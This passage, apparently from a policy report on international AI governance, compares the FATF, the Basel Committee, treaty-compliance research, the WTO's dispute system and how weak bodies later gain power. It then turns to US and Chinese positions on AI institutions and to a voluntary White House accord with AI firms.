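The FATF listed countries because their rules were weak, so the listed countries were not a random sample. They had more to change, and they could not leave the list without changing it. However, the countries that complied fastest were those where cross-border banking mattered most, as expected if market pressure was the cause. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, passed comprehensive laws more slowly than some listed countries. This is good evidence that a non-binding rule with a credible penalty can change laws faster than a binding rule without one.

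### How much money does a listing cost?

The evidence on financial harm is less consistent. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, used quarterly data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Gaps in the data reduced the main sample to 81 countries, of which the FATF had grey-listed 28. Their basic equation was

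*y* = *αd* + *βx* + *μ* + *ε*

where *y* is a country's capital inflow as a share of its GDP, *d* is 1 around the time of a grey-listing and 0 otherwise, *x* stands for other influences on the inflow, *μ* captures lasting differences between countries, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The effect of a listing is *α*.

Choosing what to include in *x* is difficult because both capital flows and listings may depend on many things. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidate variables and used lasso, a machine learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find predictors of capital inflows and again for grey-listing. They then estimated *α* in an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable selected in either run.

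Kida and Paetzold found that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP. These figures cover the period from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. With only one quarter on each side, the estimated fall was 4.8 per cent. Listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, but the result changed little when Kida and Paetzold adjusted the sample to give the listings more weight.

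Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. When they compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decision, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, their main estimate implies a loss of $325 million to $650 million a quarter, compared with about $1.9 billion for Kida and Paetzold's. Part of the gap may be because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing by excluding money that left earlier, as investors saw a bad evaluation coming.

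Other results range from clear effects to none. Kida and Paetzold cite work by Collin, Cook and Soramaki on records from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The number of payments sent to a country fell by 7 to 10 per cent after grey-listing, but payments from it did not change consistently. Morse estimated that cross-border lending to a listed country's banks fell by about 15 per cent, but that estimate covered only ten listed countries because data were missing for the rest. With 47 listed countries in the sample, the estimated fall is less than 3 per cent and is not statistically significant.

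An FATF listing probably reduces inflows to some countries, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Governments may still change their laws because they expect a large loss, even if the actual loss would be small. This makes the list easy to operate, because the FATF need not arrange a penalty every time. But the pressure could weaken if a government stayed on the list and suffered little, because others would see that they could do the same.

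### The Basel Committee and its unfinished standard

The Basel Committee relies more directly on national regulators. According to its own history, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, and it first met in February 1975. Brookings, which recommends the committee and the FATF as models for AI, wrongly states that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. This mistake makes the committee look like a quick response to a crisis, when it had existed for almost 14 years before it agreed on its first capital standard in 1988.

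Capital is the money a bank can lose before it fails to repay its depositors and other creditors. The committee sets a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A bank with $50 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs at least $4 billion of capital, before any extra buffers. Regulators write the standard into national rules and can restrict or close a bank that violates them.

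Market access helped produce the 1988 standard. In January 1987 American and British regulators proposed a common capital rule for their own banks, and other countries had reason to fear that it would also apply to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the rest of the Group of Ten agreed to a shared standard by the end of the year. The two governments with the most important financial centres could thus speed up an agreement that the full committee had struggled to reach.

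The latest standard, Basel III, shows how slow this arrangement can be when those governments hesitate. The committee finished it in December 2017 and set a starting date of January 2022, which it postponed by a year because of the pandemic. The Basel Committee (2026) reports that by 30 September 2026, three quarters of its members had published all the final rules, but only 47 per cent had fully implemented them. That was up from about a third a year earlier, as *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025) reported.

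About 85 per cent of members apply the new rules on credit risk and operational risk, but only a little over 40 per cent apply those on market risk, which covers losses from trading. The committee expects nearly all members to finish by the first half of 2027. Its figures leave out Russia, which has not updated its status since 2021.

The United States is one of the main holdouts. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) reports that American regulators proposed new rules with adjustments specific to the United States on 19 March 2026. Britain postponed its rules until January 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do, according to JD Supra. The European Union has applied most of Basel III since January 2025, but KPMG reports that it is phasing in an important part, the output floor, until 2032. The floor limits how far banks can use their own risk models to reduce the capital they must hold,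 and the committee had wanted it fully in place by 2028.

These delays resemble the wait for a treaty's ratification. Basel III has no threshold for entry into force, so willing countries could apply it without waiting for the United States, but regulators worried that their banks would lose business to American ones. The Basel Committee can't do much about the delays. It reviews members' rules and publishes grades. In 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" without imposing any penalty. It doesn't expect to publish reviews of how the EU and the United States apply the new risk weights until 2029.

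### What gave the rules force

Both bodies relied on a market that almost everyone needs. A bank that can't make payments in dollars can do little international business, and most dollar payments pass through American banks. The United States can therefore influence banks it doesn't regulate. Without this power, being placed on the grey list would cause little more than bad publicity.

The small founding groups also made agreement easier. Their members had similar economies and already controlled the main financial centres, so they could write rules that outsiders could neither delay nor ignore, and then invite others to follow them.

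Regulators could also observe the conduct they were regulating. They could check whether a country had a law against terrorist financing, or calculate a bank's capital ratio from its accounts. These measures are imperfect, since banks can underestimate their risks, but they give inspectors something definite to check. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are not yet as settled.

Finally, national regulators already had staff, legal powers and access to banks' records, so the FATF and the Basel Committee did not need to build their own inspectorates. This saved years, but it left both bodies weakest against the countries whose regulators they depend on. Morse points out that people can still hide money of doubtful origin in American trusts and real estate, yet the United States has never been on the FATF's lists.

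### Rules by the few

The FATF has 40 members, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force*, but a network of more than 200 jurisdictions applies its standards, according to FATF (2026). Most of those jurisdictions had no vote on the rules. None of the 22 places on the June 2026 grey list was a full member in its own right, though the FATF has previously grey-listed members such as Turkey and South Africa. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted 12 African countries and only three places from the global North on a 2025 version of the list.

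Poorer countries tend to have weaker financial regulation, so this pattern does not prove bias. The stronger complaint is that small, poor states must spend scarce money on a problem they might not have prioritised. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which may have little financial crime but still needs the full set of laws. Regional bodies give such countries some part in the system, but these countries joined after the founders had settled its main rules.

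Market punishment is also hard to control. Morse says that some Caribbean countries went from four or five international banks to one, and that Nauru and Vanuatu had none for a time. Basel III and other compliance costs also made small markets less attractive, so the FATF's lists were not the only cause. The FATF has asked banks to judge customers individually instead of abandoning whole countries, but it can't make them return. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital flows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of their losses after a country left the list.

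A new law does not necessarily stop much crime either. In field experiments by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, many banks, including some in the leading financial centres, were willing to serve fictitious customers whose details should have aroused suspicion. Morse finds that countries suffer fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after passing comprehensive laws, but she does not claim that the laws were the cause. The effect on money laundering is even harder to assess because nobody has good data on how much of it takes place. The FATF now gives more weight to results in its evaluations, which may help, though it has no agreed way to measure them.

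### What could play the part of the dollar in AI?

An AI body that copied the FATF would need something that states or developers could not easily do without. The dollar system is unusually suitable because a bank needs it every day, other banks can quickly cut that bank off from it, and they risk fines if they don't. Chips, cloud computing, model access and consumer markets each have some of these features.

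| Possible lever | Who controls it | How quickly a cut-off would hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and a few allies | Over months or years | Chips already sold keep working |
| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies | Almost at once | Large developers can own their data centres |
| Access to frontier models | American and Chinese developers | Almost at once | Users may switch to another model |
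| Consumer markets | Each government in its own territory | Once sales stop | Models kept for internal or military use escape |

Chips come closest to the dollar in how few governments control them. But a bank needs access to the dollar for every new payment, whereas a data centre can run for years on chips it already has. If rivals double their computing power every year, a developer cut off from new chips will have half as much computing power relative to them after one year and a quarter as much after two. That penalty is serious but too slow to stop a training run already under way.

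Cloud computing better matches the way banks enforce the FATF's rules. A provider knows who its customers are, can see how much computing power they use and can suspend them in minutes. Regulators could require it to report unusually large training runs, much as banks report suspicious payments. This would work best for small and medium-sized developers that rent their computers. Google is a frontier developer and a cloud provider, so it would police itself.

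Losing access to frontier models would hurt governments and businesses that have built services on them. The American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 showed that this can happen overnight. But cutting off access puts pressure on users of AI, while regulators are most concerned with what developers do. Users can also switch to Chinese models, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

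The United States has the most control over all three levers, so other governments could hardly use them against American developers without its help. But the EU, Japan, India or Brazil can each set conditions for selling AI to its own residents, and they could set the same conditions as a group. That would give countries without frontier developers some influence over those that have them, which the dollar system has never given small states over the United States. A developer could still leave a small market, or keep its most dangerous model in its own laboratory and sell nothing the rules cover.

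## Do weak agreements change behaviour, and do they grow stronger?

Weak agreements can change what governments do when cheating would gain them little. There is much less evidence that they restrain governments with a strong reason to cheat. Some weak bodies later gained real powers, but most took about a decade or longer, and a powerful state usually had to want the change. This matters for AI because almost all international AI bodies have started weak.

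### The case that states mostly comply

Many international lawyers doubt that treaties need penalties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the best-known statement of this view, begins by arguing that officials have too little time to reconsider the pros and cons of every treaty each time it applies. They follow the rule by default, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade everyone else.

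Governments also shape a treaty to suit themselves before they sign it. The State Department drafted the American position for the talks that produced the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, and nine other government bodies, including the space agency and the budget office, cleared it. When many governments go through this process, the resulting treaty should require little that its signatories can't accept. Chayes and Chayes argue that if breaches are common, the original agreement probably didn't reflect the interests of the states bound by it.

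They add that legal duties themselves affect how states behave. Their example is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have prompted a limited American response, such as a similar system. The same system built in breach of the treaty would have damaged relations in every area for years.

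On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. The wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the staff and money to do what it promised, or economic and social conditions may change beyond its control. Punishment does nothing to solve these problems. For a government with no laboratory able to test AI models, for example, engineers would be more useful than a fine. Chayes and Chayes also consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They would rather settle disputes over meaning, help poorer states to comply and make each party's conduct visible to the others.

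Chayes and Chayes treat states' tendency to comply as a working assumption. They accept that nobody can measure the general rate of compliance, because there is no obvious way to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also note that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

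### Compliance with easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that this may be because the treaties demand little. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken.

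An invented example shows how misleading the compliance rate can be. Suppose governments could sign any of ten pollution treaties, which require cuts of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 per cent. They would cut pollution by 5 per cent without any treaty. Without penalties, they would comply with the 5 and 10 per cent treaties and break the rest. Because they know this, they sign only those two. A researcher would find perfect compliance without penalties, and might conclude that penalties are unnecessary. If governments had signed all ten, they would have complied with only two. The two treaties they did sign lowered pollution by an average of only 2.5 percentage points more than no treaty would have.

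Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements need heavier penalties. Two states that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100 per cent agree to equal reductions. Each can gain for one period by cheating, after which the other withdraws its own concessions for a time. A state has no reason to cheat if

*g* ≤ *b* × (*δ* + *δ*² + ... + *δ*ᵀ)

where *g* is the gain from one period of cheating, *b* is what the agreement is worth to the state in each period, *T* is the number of periods that the punishment lasts, and *δ* is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. With *δ* at 0.95, the bracket comes to 1.85 for two periods and 19 for a punishment that never ends. If cheating gained a state three times the agreement's value per period, two periods of punishment would be too few and it would take four.

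As the promised tariff cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the value of the agreement. In a numerical example, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can deter cheating only on cuts of up to 37 per cent.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet arms agreement, contained no penalties and would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, which fits the claim that unenforced agreements require little. But the two powers also signed agreements without penalties to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and to make large cuts in strategic weapons in 1991. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these because the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done otherwise. That objection is less convincing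 for 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A better explanation may be that each side could have rebuilt its missiles if the other had cheated, which was a penalty without being written into the agreements.

Deliberate violations are easier to document. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two it converted were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Both governments could measure their own ships, so neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity explains the violations.

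Weak agreements on pollution and fishing have also failed. Mediterranean states removed any meaningful limit on dumping from a plan to clean up the sea in order to reach consensus, and pollution increased. Members of 11 fisheries commissions often ignored catch limits because they saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others cheated.

Both sides of the debate can cite oil tankers as evidence. Rules from 1954 limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, which keep the seawater a ship carries for stability away from the oil. Shipowners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Inspectors in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, which supports Chayes and Chayes' emphasis on transparency.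 But port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine for a discharge.

Both were probably necessary, because authorities can't detain a ship for a breach they can't detect. AI inspectors may face a similar choice, since they could check chips more easily than what developers do with them.

Much of the disagreement is about how often states gain from breaking a rule. If governments agree on a common format for reporting AI incidents, a government gains almost nothing by using a different one, so Chayes and Chayes are probably right that a government that breaks the rule needs help more than threats. But a cap on training runs would give every party a reason to exceed it in secret. Compliance with reporting formats would therefore be weak evidence that governments would keep to the cap.

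Downs and colleagues, for their part, concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But diplomats can't easily bring about such changes, whereas they can write a penalty into a treaty.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Toronto, led a team that spent ten years gathering the statistical evidence on whether treaties work. The team published its results in 2022 as *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. According to Hoffman's own account, published by Democracy Without Borders as *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the researchers searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects.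 They had published a plan beforehand, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that listed many of their comparisons, which left them less room to pick striking results afterwards.

Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier. The full analysis covered 53 treaties in six fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. The researchers found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs or security.

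They also tested whether four design features mattered: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. It concludes that new treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

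This result rests on very few treaties, so it supports Downs and colleagues less strongly than it appears to. The breakdown comes from Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*.

| Field | Treaties studied | With enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

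Outside trade and finance, the finding comes from comparing two environmental treaties with 31 others, so anything else unusual about those two would look like an effect of enforcement. The comparison is much more balanced in trade and finance, where, as Poirier told Nautilus, treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. Penalties may still matter in trade, since a government can respond to a broken agreement by raising its own tariffs even if the agreement doesn't provide for sanctions.

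Another limit of the method is that its scores depend on how precisely an effect was measured as well as how large it was. To compare outcomes as different as child deaths and imports, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that raised trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, would score 4. One that cut deaths by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10, would score only 2, though its estimated effect was ten times as large. Customs offices record trade in detail every year, so some of the advantage of trade treaties may come from better data.

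Several of the worst results concern the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the review linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for ignoring them. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* describes the same motive but notes that results vary with the method. It cites an earlier analysis by the political scientist Beth Simmons, which found a weak positive effect on measles vaccination and none on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Almost every country has ratified the convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with the rest.

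Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signature found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification, and studies that measured them from entry into force found none. Hoffman and his colleagues think that the attention and personal contacts during negotiations may matter more than the legal duty. Governments may also change their laws before they ratify, so a study that starts at ratification would miss the change. Under either explanation, a declaration might achieve some of what a treaty does without the wait, although that is hard to reconcile with the finding that only enforcement helps.

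The researchers also found that treaties had larger effects when few countries negotiated them, especially fewer than about five. Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD worked better than those from UN agencies. Since economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, this difference may largely repeat the finding about trade.

The review gives governments good reason to doubt that a treaty will work simply because it is binding. It is much weaker evidence that adding inspectors or penalties to an AI treaty would make it work. It covers only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have been studied too little to show whether they had any benefit.

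### Do weak bodies grow stronger?

A body that changes little at first may still be worth creating if it can acquire stronger powers later. Chayes and Chayes make this argument about loosely worded agreements. They write that such an agreement "may be the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem", even though critics dismiss it as the lowest common denominator.

Regular meetings can build trust and agreement on the facts before governments have to give anything up. The UN Environment Programme held its first policy meeting on the ozone layer in 1977, eight years before the Vienna Convention and ten before governments agreed to limit any chemical. Meetings also create a group of officials with a personal stake in the rules. Chayes and Chayes cite the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who described early meetings of the GATT trade agreement as a reunion of its drafters.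 Many of them would have been embarrassed to break rules they had helped to write.

An existing body can sometimes gain power without a new treaty. The International Monetary Fund's founding agreement of 1945 left unclear whether the Fund could attach economic conditions to its loans. The agreement let the Fund's governing body interpret the text, and in 1952 its executive directors decided that the Fund could set such conditions. The International Civil Aviation Organization can change technical air safety rules by a vote of its members, though states can often opt out of rules made this way. Like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, both methods avoid another round of ratification.

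Other bodies add a protocol, which is slower. Governments adopted the World Health Organization's tobacco convention in 2003 and a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, and the protocol took effect in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. In the meantime, the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's strict rules on cigarette packs before an international tribunal, and Uruguay relied on the convention in its defence and won. A treaty with few penalties can still help a government defend its own stronger laws.

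Critics of starting with weak agreements fear that a weak body will take the place of a strong one. Once it exists, governments can point to it as proof that they have acted, and campaigners and diplomats spend their time on its meetings. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues that states sometimes design institutions to be ineffective, so that they can hide a failed negotiation and relieve the pressure for real rules. One of his cases is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments created in 2000 after failing to agree on a forest treaty in 1992. There is still no global forest treaty.

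Voting rules can also make a weak start permanent. In the earlier example, eleven states vote on pollution cuts and, if all join at once, choose the level that the sixth most willing state prefers. If any later change needs three quarters of the members, or nine votes, that level stays in place because only five states want stricter cuts.

Now suppose the five most willing states begin alone and adopt the stricter level that the third prefers, and the other six join later, one at a time. Once all eleven are members, eight of them want a weaker rule, but they are one vote short of changing it. The membership is the same as before, but the rule is stricter. This works only if the six reluctant states have a reason to join on terms they dislike, such as access to the members' markets. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom developed this argument in a later paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*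 (1998), and found that agreements that admit states in order of willingness to cooperate can end up deeper than those that include everyone from the start.

For AI, this is a reason not to put too much hope in a universal body such as the UN's Global Dialogue, where any stronger mandate would need wide support among 193 states. It suggests starting with a small group that adopts demanding rules and has something to offer states that join later. But the two states that matter most, the United States and China, may not be among the most willing to adopt such rules.

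Time alone does little to strengthen a weak agreement. In 2010, the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries with too few. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews with people involved in four high-income countries after 11 months and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had not significantly changed their country's policy.

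### Eight bodies compared

The table below shows how the powers of eight international bodies or groups of treaties have changed. For those that gained power, the years run from the body's founding or first rules to the agreement that gave it its highest level of power.

| Body or treaties | Starting level | Present level | Years | Event before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaties | Assess (1985) | Penalise, through trade | 2.5 | Discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica |
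| Climate treaties | Assess (1992) | Assess; Kyoto could penalise | 9 | Governments' finding in 1995 that voluntary aims were inadequate |
| Financial Action Task Force | Set standards (1990) | Penalise, through banks | 10 | G7 pressure on offshore financial centres |
| Basel Committee | Convene (1975) | Set standards that national regulators enforce | 13 | American and British proposal of 1987 |
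| Oil pollution from ships | Set standards (1954) | Penalise, through ports | 24 | A series of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspect a few projects (1957) | Inspect, including for undeclared material | 40 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 |
| World trade rules | Set standards (1948) | Penalise, but partly disabled since 2019 | 47 | American retaliation outside the rules |
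| Biological Weapons Convention | Set standards (1975) | Set standards | No change in 51 | None, despite Russia's admission of a secret programme in 1992 |

These eight are not a random sample. They are well known partly because most became important, and historians have written less about bodies that met for decades without gaining any power. The table therefore makes hardening look more common than it is, for much the same reason that compliance rates make treaties look more effective than they are. Even in this favourable group, the seven that gained power took a median of 13 years to do so.

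Agreements often grew stronger after a shock, but a shock alone was not enough. Russia's admission was at least as alarming as the discoveries in Iraq, but it produced no inspectors. The cases differed in the position of the United States, which favoured stronger rules on ozone, money laundering, bank capital, tankers, nuclear inspections and trade disputes, but rejected the Kyoto Protocol and the draft protocol on biological inspections. This pattern comes from a period of unusual American dominance, and eight cases can't establish a rule. For frontier AI, China's position would matter as well.

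The table also does not show that starting weak saved any time. The ozone negotiators clearly benefited from the Vienna Convention, which had already brought the same governments together. It seems less likely that trade negotiators needed 47 years of practice, and they might have agreed on a stronger system sooner if the first one had never existed.

### How the World Trade Organization gained a court and lost it

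Enforcement power can also disappear, and trade is the clearest case. Under the GATT, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. Members authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. The United States often acted without authorisation. Between 1974 and 1994, it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT, according to research that Downs and colleagues cite. Other governments disliked this and had reason to accept stronger common rules in the hope of restraining the United States.

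The World Trade Organization (WTO) ended this veto in 1995. A government with a complaint first asks for consultations. If these fail to settle the dispute within 60 days, it can demand a panel, usually of three trade specialists, to decide the case. The panel's report becomes binding unless every member votes to reject it, which the winner has no reason to do. Before that, either side could appeal on points of law to an Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom heard each case. If the loser then failed to comply within a reasonable time, the winner could raise tariffs on the loser's goods enough to match its own losses.

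This system could restrain even the United States. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The Appellate Body upheld a ruling against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. But by then they had protected American steelmakers for 21 months, and WTO sanctions do not make up for past losses. In Downs and colleagues' model, a penalty deters only if it exceeds what the violator gains, so one that matches the victim's continuing losses may be too small.

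The Appellate Body's weak point was that its judges were appointed by consensus, so any government could block an appointment, even though none could block a ruling alone. American officials complained that the body created duties that WTO members had never accepted and took longer than the 90 days allowed for an appeal. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear an appeal. That judge's term ended in November 2020, and five years later all seven seats were still empty. WTO members promised in 2022 to have a fully working system again by 2024, but missed that deadline.

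Governments took 47 years to make trade rulings binding. One government then disabled the final stage of the dispute process in less than four years, without leaving the organisation or amending the treaty. Opponents of an AI inspectorate could do the same if its director, judges or budget regularly needed every member's consent.

Panels still hear cases, and governments settle some disputes through them. But a loser can now appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. The WTO can't adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the winner never gets permission to retaliate. In December 2022, Indonesia appealed a ruling against its ban on nickel ore exports, in a case brought by the European Union. The United States appealed the next month, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

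In 2020, the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute for the empty Appellate Body, in which arbitrators hear appeals between governments that agree to take part. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States and India have not. The European Union changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate without a final ruling when an opponent appeals to the empty Appellate Body, much as the United States used to retaliate without the GATT's permission.

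## What decides which design governments adopt?

The positions of the United States and, to a lesser extent, China explain more about today's AI bodies than any other factor. Crises have often made governments act faster, but they have seldom led quickly to inspectors or penalties. The ability to verify compliance, the preferences of AI companies and rivalry between blocs also matter, but so far they have affected the bodies' terms and membership more than whether those bodies get power over developers.

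### Does the problem or the most powerful state shape the institution?

Political scientists have two main explanations for why governments choose one design over another. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal set out the first in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They assume that governments deliberately design institutions to solve a particular problem, so anyone who understands the problem should be able to predict the design. They compare designs on five features: who can join, which issues the institution covers, how centralized its work is, how members share control, and how easily they can adapt its rules or escape them.

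Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal then derive 16 conjectures about these features. For example, they expect an institution to admit fewer members and centralize more of its work when states have strong reasons to cheat. They also expect central monitoring to be more common when states can't see what others are doing. When nobody can predict how the rules will work out, they expect members to want more flexibility. They expect a state that contributes more than the others to get more control.

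A limit on training runs would tempt states to cheat, cheating would be hard to detect, and nobody knows how AI will develop. The theory therefore predicts a small club with central monitoring and rules that members can easily revise. Governments have instead created a UN dialogue that is open to every member state and has no monitoring. A defender of the theory could answer that governments aren't trying to limit training yet. On this view, they want to learn about AI and share its benefits, and a scientific panel and an annual meeting suit that purpose. This may be right, but it also shows how hard the theory is to refute, because almost any design can look rational if we infer the problem governments are solving from the institution they created.

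The theory better explains treaties that governments have concluded. Koremenos tested part of it in 2007 on a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations. About half had provisions for settling disputes, and these provisions were more common where states had reason to cheat or faced serious uncertainty. But the sample left out informal agreements and failed negotiations, which make up most of the history of AI governance so far.

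In *The Origins of Informality* (2020), Roger attributes the growth of informal international organisations largely to changes inside powerful states. Polarised politics makes it harder to get a treaty through a legislature, and independent regulators like to deal directly with their counterparts abroad. On this account, AI bodies will stay informal as long as American presidents can't count on 67 Senate votes for a treaty, even if the problem requires formal ones.

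Both explanations can be partly true, but they differ on what would change the outcome. If someone invented a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing, rational design theory would predict stronger agreements, while Roger's account would predict little change until American politics changed too.

### Why Washington prefers voluntary terms

A state that hosts most of the developers can refuse to let inspectors in, so its preferences limit how much power an international body can have over those developers. The naval arms race after the First World War shows how much depends on the leading states. Leicht recounts in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the race continued for four years despite good arguments against it and high costs. It paused in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

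Other governments can sometimes go ahead regardless. In July 1998, 120 states adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court, although the United States and China voted against it. The statute took effect four years later. The court can imprison people, but it depends on its members to make arrests, and in 2025 the United States sanctioned several of its judges. An AI inspectorate founded without those two countries would have few frontier laboratories to inspect. It could still set conditions for foreign models sold in its members' markets, much as the court can try a non-member's citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory.

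The US government has given several reasons for rejecting international regulation. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, when asked about cooperation with China, President Trump said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

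Better drafting could partly answer the first two objections, for example by exempting small developers or leaving enforcement to national regulators. Trump's reason is harder to accommodate, because a government that expects to win a race gains little from an agreement to slow down. Leicht adds that the United States doesn't need other countries' help to regulate its own companies. Congress could pass stricter rules for OpenAI or Google if it wanted to.

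The administration has chosen voluntary terms at home too. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they also said they would work to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

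Trump called the White House accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

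The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time, and Trump has talked of a board of about ten people to oversee the industry. But the accord was between one government and six companies under its jurisdiction, so it needed no foreign consent, and the president still accepted promises instead of legal requirements. A lack of international agreement therefore cannot be the only reason that frontier AI has no inspectors.

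### What China, Europe and the middle powers want

China's stated position is much more favorable to international institutions. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, presumably including American controls on chips.

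This doesn't show that China would accept inspectors. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. As long as the United States rejects a strong body, China can endorse the general idea without giving up much, so nobody knows how it would respond to a serious offer.

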